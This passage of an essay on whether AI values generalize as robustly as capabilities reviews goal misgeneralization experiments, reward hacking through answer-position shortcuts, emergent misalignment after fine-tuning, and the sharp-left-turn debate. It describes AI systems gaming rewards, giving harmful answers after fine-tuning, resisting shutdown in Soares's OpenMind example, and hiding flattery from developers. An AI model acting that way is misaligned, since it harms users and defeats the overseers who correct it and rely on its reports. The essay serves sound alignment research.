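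Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) are more pessimistic about whether robust classifiers have learned human concepts. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, they estimated how many independent ways an image can vary while a network remains confident that it shows, say, a cat. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. For an ordinary network, the estimate was about 3,060, so the image can vary in nearly any direction, and most of the "cats" look like static. For real photos of one class, it was about 10. The most robust networks reached about 250, a big improvement that still leaves room for a vast number of "cats" that no person would recognise. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial images a warm-up problem for alignment, and suspect that getting good behaviour across all possible images and texts will be even harder.

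Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested directly whether robust classifiers agree with people. They searched for images on which two of four robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people which of the two was right. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50% because people were choosing between two conflicting answers, but any one classifier could have scored well above that, and none did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that weren't involved in making the images. They agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Neither larger nor more robust classifiers did noticeably better.

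Reznik and colleagues explain how this fits with the earlier result. Adversarial training directly teaches a classifier the right answer only in a small neighbourhood around each training photo, and their images lay outside those neighbourhoods.

### Attacks and answers for values

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, raised a related objection in the comments on Davis's essay. For adversarial training, researchers need to know which attacks are allowed and what the right answer is for each one. With images, they can use a simple rule that the attacker may change each pixel by only a small amount and the right answer stays the same.

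Neither part of the trick works for values. If the attacker is a very capable AI looking for plans that score well, it can propose anything, so there is no short list of allowed changes. A small change to a plan's text can also change the right answer. For example, changing one digit of an account number can turn a payment into a theft.

Developers could ask people to judge each new case, but Dai thinks this would be slow and expensive because current systems need so many examples. He also worries that adversarial inputs could mislead people's judgements about values. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, whose result encouraged Davis about classifiers, makes this worry more plausible.

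Someone replied to Dai that human and machine vision grow more alike with scale. When an image's shape and texture conflict, as in a cat with an elephant's skin, people identify the object by shape 96% of the time. A vision model with 22 billion weights did so 87% of the time, much more often than earlier models. Dai answered that this improvement had taken a decade or more. If the first very powerful AI systems have slightly wrong values, being able to fix them ten years later may not help.

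A different response is that values don't need this level of protection. Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that training an AI to have good values is not like computer security. If nobody is searching for errors, this is a reasonable answer to Gilmer's spheres, where only a search could find them. It is less reassuring about errors that become common when circumstances change.

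### What Wu's explanation predicts about honesty

If learned values fail in the way Wu describes for Go, their errors should cluster where a simpler rule fits the common cases and the exceptions are rare in training.

Suppose developers want an assistant to follow the rule "say what you believe is true", but it could instead learn "say what raters accept". They train it on a million rated answers. Raters can check the facts in 999,000 of them, so both rules lead to the same answer. Raters can't check the other 1,000, but in half of those they prefer the true answer anyway. The rules lead to different answers in the remaining 500 cases, or 0.05%, which is roughly as rare as large rings are in Go.

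An assistant with the wrong rule would pass any ordinary honesty test. It would fail on work that nobody could check, such as a long data analysis, where the wrong rule and the right one might lead to different answers in a large share of cases. Wu's explanation therefore predicts that the assistant should be honest about capital cities but not about whether it ran a test it says it ran. Different companies' assistants should have similar gaps if they learned from similar ratings. A few hundred corrected examples from medicine should fix the problem in medicine without helping much in law, just as KataGo's practice on some rings left it weak on others.

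There are reasons to expect an assistant to learn honesty less well than KataGo learned Go. When KataGo misjudged a ring and lost, the training software recorded a loss, so even the few examples it had pushed it towards the right concept. But a rater who believes a false answer gives it a higher score, so the 500 answers push the assistant towards the wrong rule, and collecting more ratings from the same people pushes it further.

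In learned values, however, the wrong rule may not be the simpler one. KataGo's running total clearly takes less memory than a correct count. But an assistant that gives the answers raters accept has to work out the true answer in most cases, because raters usually check, and also has to predict which errors they will miss. Giving its best estimate of the truth skips the second step. Pretraining complicates this comparison, because learning to predict human writing already teaches a model a lot about what people find convincing, so it isn't obvious which rule gradient descent would reach first.

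Language models are also trained on far more material about rare cases than KataGo was. An undecided large ring in a professional game is so unusual that it tends to make the Go news, but KataGo learned only from its own games. A language model's training data includes such news, along with novels, court reports and philosophy papers, which are full of situations where ordinary rules about honesty fail because those situations are interesting. This should fill many gaps in a model's concept of honesty, but it does less for the model's disposition to act on that concept. So the move from premise 2 to premise 3 looks weak for concepts and somewhat stronger for dispositions.

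### How far should the Go result move a sceptic?

Take someone who gave brittle values a 20% chance before hearing about KataGo. In odds, that is 1 to 4. Bayes' rule says how to update:

new odds = old odds × P(Go flaw if values are brittle) / P(Go flaw if values are robust)

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is large only when the Go flaw would be surprising if learned values were robust. How surprising it would be depends on the person's other beliefs, as these illustrative figures show.

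| What the sceptic believed beforehand | P(flaw if brittle) | P(flaw if robust) | Ratio | New chance of brittle values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values are learned concepts like any other | 75% | 25% | 3 | 43% |
| Values might hold up even if skills have gaps | 75% | 50% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Adversarial images had already shown that nearly all networks have such gaps | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 22% |

The middle row seems about right. By 2022 researchers had known about adversarial images for most of a decade, so a flaw in a strong network was not a great surprise. The Go result still added some evidence, because the flaw involved a basic concept in a simple game and survived a deep search. But a ratio of 3 requires values to be as exposed to such flaws as liberties were. Some differences between Go and honesty suggest that values are more exposed, and others suggest that they are less so.

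The results for Go and images both reflect the tendency of gradient descent to select whatever predicts well in training, so someone who has already updated on one should update less on the other.

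## In which experiments did the skill survive and the goal change?

KataGo kept trying to win after its judgement of the board had failed. In 2022 two groups of researchers published experiments with the opposite result, in which systems stayed competent in a new situation but pursued an unintended goal. Most were small game-playing agents, and researchers have since run similar tests on language models.

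### A coin, a piece of cheese and some keys

Langosco and colleagues used simple video games that generate new levels automatically, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to a random reachable spot, the agent still handled the obstacles and enemies well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

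The researchers got the same result in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. The cheese was in the top right corner of every training maze, and when they moved it, the mouse still went to that corner. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers had shape in mind.

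In the last game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test levels, there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys because it picked up keys more often than it opened chests, which made keys an easier target to learn.

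### How much variety does it take to fix this?

Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent also ran past the coin when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, but an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

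Training the mouse to follow the cheese was harder. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in the top right corner, the mouse kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large.

Shah and colleagues found a similar problem when they changed only the length of a game. Their agent gained points for apples and lost points when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. In training, games lasted 25 steps and monsters were nearly always around. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step games had seen what happens after the monsters are gone, and it played almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

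These repairs worked because the researchers knew which feature to vary. An algorithm can partly replace that knowledge by choosing training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports that this helps, since a system with the wrong goal does badly on the levels where its goal and the intended one differ. But the algorithm can only choose among levels that the designers' software can produce. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the real world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and that designers can't anticipate all of them.

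The coin failure was also much easier to fix than KataGo's failure with rings, partly because a coin's position is a single feature, while fights over rings vary in many ways. The tests also differed in that Langosco and colleagues placed coins at random, whereas KataGo's opponents searched for positions that would make it fail.

### The agent that followed a bad guide

The best example from Shah and colleagues is an agent that another team had built to study learning by imitation, with no intention of making it fail. It had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in the right order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. It didn't know the order at the start, but in training it often had a partner that did, so it learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

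Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always went in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and was penalised repeatedly, scoring far worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent could observe the penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop.

Their definition requires that the agent could still have achieved the intended goal, which Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't. This condition matters here because an agent that could never find the order without a guide would simply lack a skill.

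The condition is easier to apply to their language-model example. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, a prompt containing ten worked dialogues. In each one, the model asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression such as j + o − 6. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When an expression had no unknowns, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the right answer. It could do the sum, but it behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first.

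They also list a possible example that is closer to what people mean by values. InstructGPT gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. It may have learned from harmless questions to be informative, then done the same with harmful ones. But the people rating its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so training may have rewarded such advice directly.

Shah and colleagues set up many of their examples to produce this failure, as did Langosco and colleagues. The experiments therefore show that goals can go wrong while skills survive, but they provide little evidence about how often this happens.

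### The coin test for language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a close equivalent of CoinRun on language models. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They then trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct choices. Every reward was accurate, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always picking A. They tested the models on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled.

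Llama 3.1-8B scored 31% on this test, down from 82%, and picked A 94% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B picked A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the 7-billion-weight Qwen model was affected much less than the slightly larger Llama.

A low score alone could mean that the models had forgotten how to do maths, so the researchers read the reasoning that each model wrote before its answer. In one problem, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. An AI judge found sound reasoning followed by the wrong choice in 66% of that model's answers. A stricter check, which looked only for the right number at the end of the reasoning, found this pattern in 19%. After training on shuffled answers, the figures were 6% and 0%. So at least part of the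 skill survived, but the model had stopped using it to choose its answers.

The habit of picking A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B picked A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on shuffled answers. For some models, 200 more training steps with shuffled maths answers did not remove the habit.

### Was it a wrong goal or something simpler?

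One objection is that these agents made perceptual errors. Langosco and colleagues themselves say that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed position might not recognise it elsewhere. If so, the coin agent's failure was one of skill, like that of KataGo, which had a faulty concept of a liberty.

The evidence is mixed on whether the agent could recognise the coin. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score. You'd expect that if the agent couldn't recognise the coin, but also if it could and nothing in its training had made the coin matter. The objection is weaker for the keys and chests, because that agent had to recognise both objects to earn any reward in training and could still open chests in the test. It did make one perceptual error, spending the rest of some games trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

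Another objection is that the agents had no goals, only habits. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of the paper by Shah and colleagues, said in an interview that such a system might be "just following the wrong heuristic". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes her and concludes that the experiments establish goal misgeneralization only in behaviour, because nobody could see what the systems had learned internally.

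Langosco and colleagues found evidence that supports this objection. They trained an agent with two networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and walked through every time, away from the place its critic rated highest. The actor had learned to go right while the critic had learned to value the wall, so the agent as a whole had no single wrong goal.

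Their statistical definition doesn't settle the matter either. When they tried it on hand-built paths through a small grid, a path that headed for the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a purposeful agent, compared with 7% for a path that wandered until it hit a memorised route. The definition therefore separates purposeful movement from being lost, but a fixed habit of walking to one particular square would also count as purposeful.

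Mishra and colleagues found a better way to tell a habit from a preference: they asked models to choose between killing people for money and an honest career, then swapped the order of the options. A Qwen2.5-1.5B model trained with every answer at A chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A, and never when it was option B. The original model chose killing at most 4% of the time. So training had taught the model to pick A, and a test that only listed killing as option A would have made this look like a serious change in values.

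A system with a goal will look for another route when its usual one is blocked, which a system with a habit generally won't do. On that basis, the coin agent is probably best described as having a habit of going right, while the key collector is closer to having a goal. Hadshar notes a reply to the whole objection, which is that a sufficiently capable system acting on a wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever is going on inside it. This reply is reasonable for deciding whether to deploy a particular system, but it helps less with predicting what the system will do in a new setting, which is the purpose of the argument about brittle values.

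### Emergent misalignment

The most striking results on language models come from changing the model rather than the questions. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it a short extra round of training on a narrow set of examples, all of them code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these answers, including advice to users to electrocute themselves and support for eradicating humanity.

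The purpose of the flawed code seems to matter. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. One explanation is that the model learns what sort of character would write such code for an unsuspecting user. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation. It identifies patterns of internal activity linked to a "misaligned persona", and reports that a model behaves worse when they are strengthened and better when they are weakened. It also reports the effect after training on wrong answers in many other subjects, and after reinforcement learning.

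In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on 168 prompts outside those subjects.

### Did general ability survive?

If fine-tuning damages a model, its bad answers may be a failure of skill. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores on some standard tests hardly dropped after fine-tuning, but Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that few studies have checked a broad enough range of abilities.

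Domingues and colleagues measured both sides in eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 different datasets. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning. If a model behaved badly at a rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its shift is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now behaves badly every time. For example, a model that goes from behaving badly 10% of the time to 37% has a shift of 0.3. The ability column below averages scores on three tests of science questions, maths problems and following instructions.

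| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

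Six of the eight models kept their test scores within two points, but five of those six still shifted noticeably. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers, the shift was close to zero, so the content of the answers caused the shift.

Qwen3-8B did slightly better on the ability tests, but far fewer of its free-form answers made sense (last column). The researchers scored only the coherent answers for bad behaviour, so incoherence can't directly produce the shift, though those answers may not be typical. Skill and values separated most clearly in Gemma-4-31B, which stayed coherent and kept its test scores. Seven of its eight behaviours barely changed, but deception shifted by 0.425.

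Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues think its unusual design may be the reason, because their fine-tuning method could adjust only part of the model. They trained each model once per dataset, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

Insecure code, the dataset that started this line of research, had surprisingly little effect. Averaged over the eight models, it produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues originally used, though it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Bad advice had a stronger effect. The large effect found in GPT-4o therefore doesn't carry over to every model and training method.

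Measured misalignment rates also depend on how answers are scored. Gupta and colleagues got rates from 3.7% to 12.9% for the same set of answers by changing which AI model judged them and how it applied the cut-off. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on harmless but odd material, 5.9% of its coherent answers were scored as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art, and 4.5% after training on toilet-themed answers. Rates of 27% or 35% are therefore harder to dismiss than a rate of 5%, which may mean very little.

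A fairer measure subtracts the harm that any fine-tuning does. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models fine-tuned on secure code. One prompt was an unfinished sentence about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code and "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code. Both completions are fluent and sensible, so lost skill doesn't explain the difference.

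The OpenAI work found that a small amount of harmless training data can reverse emergent misalignment, even if the data is unrelated to alignment. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that this reversal can be incomplete. A misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers after training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. But with a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original training, it was still substantially misaligned on two of the eight standard questions.

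Good values can fade under ordinary training too. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that presented concern for animals as normal for an AI assistant. The model then scored 76.8% on a test of compassion towards animals. After 2,500 examples of standard assistant training, none of them about animals, it scored 47.9%. The drop is unlikely to reflect lost skill, because similar training raised the score of a base model that had not seen the documents from 10% to between 17% and 20%. Before the assistant training, the model had also become more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, so the value had generalised well.

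### What do these results say about brittle skills?

The argument from Go depends on the inference that if a system's skills are brittle, its values are brittle too. The experiments refute the converse, that brittle values imply brittle skills, or equivalently that robust skills guarantee robust values. The agent that followed a bad guide is a sufficient counterexample, because it had robust skills and the wrong goal. But the experiments don't support the inference itself, which is about systems whose skills have failed.

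These experiments could hardly have tested whether brittle capabilities predict brittle values, because they leave out systems with brittle capabilities. Langosco and colleagues list fairly robust skills as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, since an agent that has only memorised moves fails in a new level. Shah and colleagues likewise exclude any system that couldn't have achieved the intended goal.

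Suppose there are 100 systems, 60 with robust skills and 40 with brittle ones, and experiments show that 15 of the 60 (25%) have brittle values. Brittle skills predict brittle values only if the share among the other 40 is higher, and we can't learn that by studying the 60. Finding more value failures among the 60 would only lower the possible difference between the groups. If 54 of the 60 (90%) had brittle values, the share among the 40 could be at most 10 points higher.

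The results do give some support to premise 2, that training produces skills and values by the same process. The coin agent learned to jump and learned where to go from the same rewards in the same levels. Its jumping was robust because the layout of the levels varied, but its target was not, because the coin was always in the same place. KataGo's weakness with rare large rings fits the same pattern. Checking which situations an assistant's honesty training left out may therefore be a better way to predict whether its honesty will fail than checking whether it is bad at something else.

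The figures from Domingues and colleagues come closest to a direct test of the inference. The two models that lost more than five points of ability had an average shift of 0.39, compared with 0.17 for the other six. This is weak support, because nearly all of the difference comes from Ministral. The other model that lost ability, Gemma-3-4B, shifted by 0.22, about the same as the larger Gemma-3 model, which lost none. Eight models are also too few to establish a pattern, and a drop in test scores after fine-tuning differs from a hidden weakness like KataGo's.

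## Are errors in values corrected the way errors in skill are?

The evidence so far mostly describes systems as they were at the end of training. After training, a capable agent can notice and fix some of its own mistakes. Some alignment researchers think it will do this for mistakes in its skills but not in its values. If they are right, a system's skills and values could be equally brittle at first, and its skills could then become much more reliable while its values stay brittle.

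### A wrong logarithm and a wrong desire

Suppose a model practised on many logarithm problems, and by accident nearly all the answers began with a 2. It learned to calculate logarithms, because it had to get the other digits right, but it also picked up a habit of writing 2 first. Later, an engineer asks it to model a footbridge in a storm. A gust sets the bridge swinging by 60 cm, the swing shrinks by about 5% a second, and the model has to work out when it will be down to 1 cm:

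t = ln(60) / 0.05

The logarithm is about 4.09, so the correct answer is 82 seconds. Out of habit, the model writes 2.09 instead, which gives 42 seconds. But when it runs its simulation, the bridge is still swinging by more than 7 cm after 42 seconds. The model checks its work, finds the wrong logarithm and corrects it.

The model corrected the arithmetic error without needing supervision, because the error interfered with its goal. A model with terrible goals would have corrected it too, because its plans would also depend on correct arithmetic.

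Suppose developers train an assistant to be kind, but the raters give slightly higher marks to answers that flatter them. The assistant ends up wanting to do things that seem kind, and also wanting people to depend on it. If it later notices the second desire, no failed simulation shows that the desire is a mistake. A user who comes back every day for reassurance satisfies it. The assistant might still decide that it dislikes this desire, but it has to decide using the values it already has. Those values could also lead it to drop the kindness, or to merge the two desires into a trait that nobody planned.

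Suppose an agent expects outcome f(a) from action a and observes outcome o. It can compare the two, and a mismatch shows that its picture of the world is wrong. Now let U(o) be how highly the agent values o, and V(o) how highly its developers wanted it to value o. The error in its values is U(o) − V(o), which the agent can't calculate without some information about V, and that information has to come from people.

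Humans, too, correct errors in skill more readily than errors in values. A rush of adrenaline helped our ancestors escape from tigers, but it hurts a student in a maths exam, so students learn to calm themselves down. The desire for sex led our ancestors to have children. With contraception it often doesn't, but few people see this as a fault in their desires that they should fix.

### Ability is a broad target

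Training also favors ability. It adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and almost any loss falls as a model becomes more capable. If developers mean to train a model on weather records but load the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model won't learn the weather records, but it will still learn a great deal. Even a model that learns to fool its grader may become more capable by doing so.

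Good values lower a model's training loss only if someone has carefully designed the loss to reward them. For example, a model that has to solve ten million calculus problems in a row might care about people and occasionally spend a few steps wondering whether this is the best use of its time. A model that cares only about the next problem would score slightly better, so training would favour it, although no developer wanted that. This problem arises even within the training distribution.

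Experiments give this argument some support. In *Selective Generalization*, mixing a limited number of helpful, honest and harmless examples into a model's training on another task did not make the model better behaved in general. Giving those examples more weight did, but also made it worse at the task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a different method, which added documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI partway through training. The choice of documents affected behaviour in situations close to those the documents covered. In ordinary chat, both kinds of document improved behaviour by about the same amount, so what they taught about good conduct can't explain the improvement. When the model worked as an agent, neither kind made any detectable difference. In both of these less familiar settings, more reinforcement learning had a larger effect than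 the documents did.

However, giving a model good values may not reduce its ability much. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that choosing the text for pretraining can shape a model's dispositions while lowering its average score on seven standard tests by at most 4 percentage points. This weakens the claim that good values and performance conflict in training. But it doesn't show that training would produce good values by default, because someone had to choose the text for that purpose.

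If good values were a very narrow target, you would expect today's models to miss it badly, but people who work with them disagree about whether they do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned, though he remains very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes the opposite view of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It says that current AIs often aim to appear successful and barely seem to try on tasks that are very hard to check.

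### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares gives the best-known version of this argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", in which some AI system eventually becomes good at fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour doesn't carry over.

Soares compares ability to a well that AI systems slide into under many different kinds of training, because the rules of accurate thinking are the same everywhere. But a system in the well could be pursuing almost any goal, and he sees no similar well that pulls systems towards the goals people intended.

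He illustrates this with an imaginary company called OpenMind. OpenMind trains its AI in many video games where certain characters are allowed to remove the AI from play, and the AI learns to let them. It also learns to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes much more capable and stops accepting shutdown, because a system that has been shut down can't achieve its goals.

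Soares makes a stronger claim than the argument about logarithms and flattery, which implies only that wrong values stay wrong. He thinks that growing ability also destroys good behaviour that training had put in place. He admits he is mostly summarising his position rather than arguing for it. He also says people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects, which makes his view hard to test before it is too late.

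His main evidence is human evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who went to the moon and invented condoms. Quintin Pope objects in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that our sudden gain in ability had causes specific to evolution. As Steven Byrnes (2025) summarises Pope's reasoning in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, humans pass on ideas far more efficiently than other animals do. Language models already learn from ideas that people have written down, so Pope argues that they have no similar jump ahead of them.

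Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training and replaces it with a story about a designer called Ev. Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sweet food and an aversion to pain, checks that they do well in Africa, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control pills. The drives still work as she built them, but people have invented options she never tested. Byrnes expects the makers of a very capable AI to be surprised in the same way.

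It isn't obvious that Ev should be disappointed. Byrnes cites Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, who point out that people still have children and haven't gone extinct. He replies that the story doesn't specify exactly what Ev wanted, so she could be pleased or horrified, but she would certainly be surprised.

### Kumar's list

Ramana Kumar collected nine arguments for Soares's claim and seven against it in *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022), which Byrnes recommends as a summary. Many of the arguments are opposing answers to the same few questions.

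| Question | Ability generalizes further | Values keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Which is simpler to learn? | A few simple laws underlie general ability, but no such laws describe what people want. | A model that already understands people only needs something that points it at what they want. |
| Which gets better feedback? | The world punishes false beliefs more reliably than training punishes wrong goals. | Training on human preferences punishes bad behaviour too, and AI can help to produce more of that training data. |
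| Do they conflict? | A good planner works around obstacles, and correction by humans is an obstacle. | Useful systems, such as a chip designer, may not need to pursue goals in the wider world. |
| What has happened so far? | Humans outgrew what evolution selected them for, and some trained agents kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal. | GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train, and teaching it to summarise text as people wanted cost thousands. |
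| Will there be warning? | A jump in ability could defeat every safety method at once. | Companies work hard on every valuable skill, so progress will be gradual and they can test each method on slightly weaker systems. |

The disagreement about feedback matters most for self-correction. Raters penalise bad behaviour, as the optimists say, but only when they recognise it. Developers can revise the ratings when they notice a problem, but they may miss one that looks like success. On the other hand, people's judgments are confused or inconsistent mostly in borderline cases. If they understood that a plan would kill them, they would reliably object to it.

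Ratings also usually stop when the model goes into use, while a faulty bridge design fails whether or not anyone is rating it. So even if feedback on values and feedback on skills were equally accurate during training, only skills would keep getting feedback afterwards.

### The case that values generalize further

Beren Millidge (2024) argues for the reverse of Soares's claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, mainly on the grounds that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. In mathematics, checking a proof generally takes far less work than finding one. Most people can tell whether they'd like to live in a peaceful country, but few know how to end a civil war. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it.

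Byrnes points out that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences will already cover many things that nobody can do yet, so the AI's values could be ahead of its abilities in unfamiliar situations.

Millidge also thinks that a model gains an understanding of values with almost no extra training. People constantly write about what they want, so a model that learns to predict their writing has to learn a lot about what they want. A commenter on Byrnes's review adds that this makes an AI's instructions much more detailed than Ev's, since she had only crude drives such as hunger to use.

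Reward models are Millidge's main technical evidence. They are often a small layer added to a large language model, and developers spend little effort on them compared with the model itself. If such a simple addition can judge answers well, the language model must already contain most of what is needed to judge them.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares this kind of reward model with an implicit one, which scores an answer by how likely a language model is to write it. The implicit models relied more on superficial features of the wording and often generalized worse, especially when the wording changed. The design Millidge described did better, which supports him, but a small change in how a system judges answers can make its judgement more brittle.

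He also argues that caution is a good policy for values. An AI that doesn't know whether an outcome is good can assume it's bad and avoid it, whereas assuming the worst won't help an AI that doesn't know how to build a bridge. This is a real advantage, but only when the system knows it is unsure. KataGo was more than 99% confident of winning for most of the games it lost to the ring trick, and an assistant that values being depended on may have no doubt about that value either.

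Much of Millidge's case is about concepts and evaluators, but the flattering assistant's problem is its disposition. It could understand kindness very well and still prefer to be needed. Millidge partly concedes this, saying he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that acts partly on trained habits. He also warns that a powerful system optimizing directly against a reward model could find the reward model's flaws.

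Byrnes thinks the two sides are imagining different amounts of supervision. If people check an AI's work at each step, they can judge each new option as it comes up, and Millidge's argument works well. Byrnes is more worried about an AI that generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them without people. Such a system keeps creating situations that nobody has judged. Its beliefs still get tested against the world in those situations, but nothing similar tests its values. He leans towards pessimism, though he considers the question open.

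### Could a model correct its own values?

The flattering assistant might also want to have the values its developers intended. Its mistake would then be much more like the wrong logarithm, because what the developers intended is a fact about the world that the assistant can investigate. It can read their guidelines, ask them questions and compare the answers with its own behaviour. If it sees that it encourages dependence when the guidelines rule that out, it has found an error that interferes with something it wants.

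If an AI system wants its values corrected, its developers don't have to get every value right in advance. But that desire has to be strong enough to override the system's other desires, and it can be slightly wrong itself. For example, an assistant that wants its developers' approval may hide its flattery instead of correcting it. Checking itself more carefully won't solve the problem, because it will still be using the wrong standard.

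Perhaps a model could find such errors just by thinking. Byrnes distinguishes testing an idea against new evidence from judging whether it makes sense and fits with everything else one knows. Such judgement can achieve a great deal on its own, since mathematicians built up their whole subject without software to check their proofs. So reflection can correct beliefs even without new evidence.

Reflection can also reveal that two values conflict. The assistant might realise that it sometimes flatters people by saying untrue things, which conflicts with its honesty. But noticing the conflict doesn't determine which value it should revise. It could stop flattering people or decide that honesty has exceptions. Byrnes's story gives human examples, such as people who take Ozempic because they dislike how their hunger works, or Adderall because they dislike how their attention works. They are changing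 what Ev gave them to suit what they want now, regardless of what she intended.

Reflection counts as outside feedback only to the extent that it draws on information from outside. A language model has a lot of this information from training, including what many people have said about flattery and friendship. Thinking about those views means drawing on evidence about human values, though the model still has to care what the evidence shows. Some models may care enough. Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want if it knew more and thought for longer over what a typical person would want under the same conditions, though he considers it a close call.

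AI systems can also repair values when people supply the standard. Anthropic had Claude work on ten kinds of alignment failure in other models, such as violating people's privacy. Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained and tested the models without people directing each step. Anthropic measured how much each method closed the gap to a perfect score on public tests, and excluded methods that damaged the models' general abilities. Claude could work on bad dispositions this way only because others had written tests that exposed the errors. OpenAI also relied on an outside source when it retrained misaligned models on correct information to improve their behaviour.

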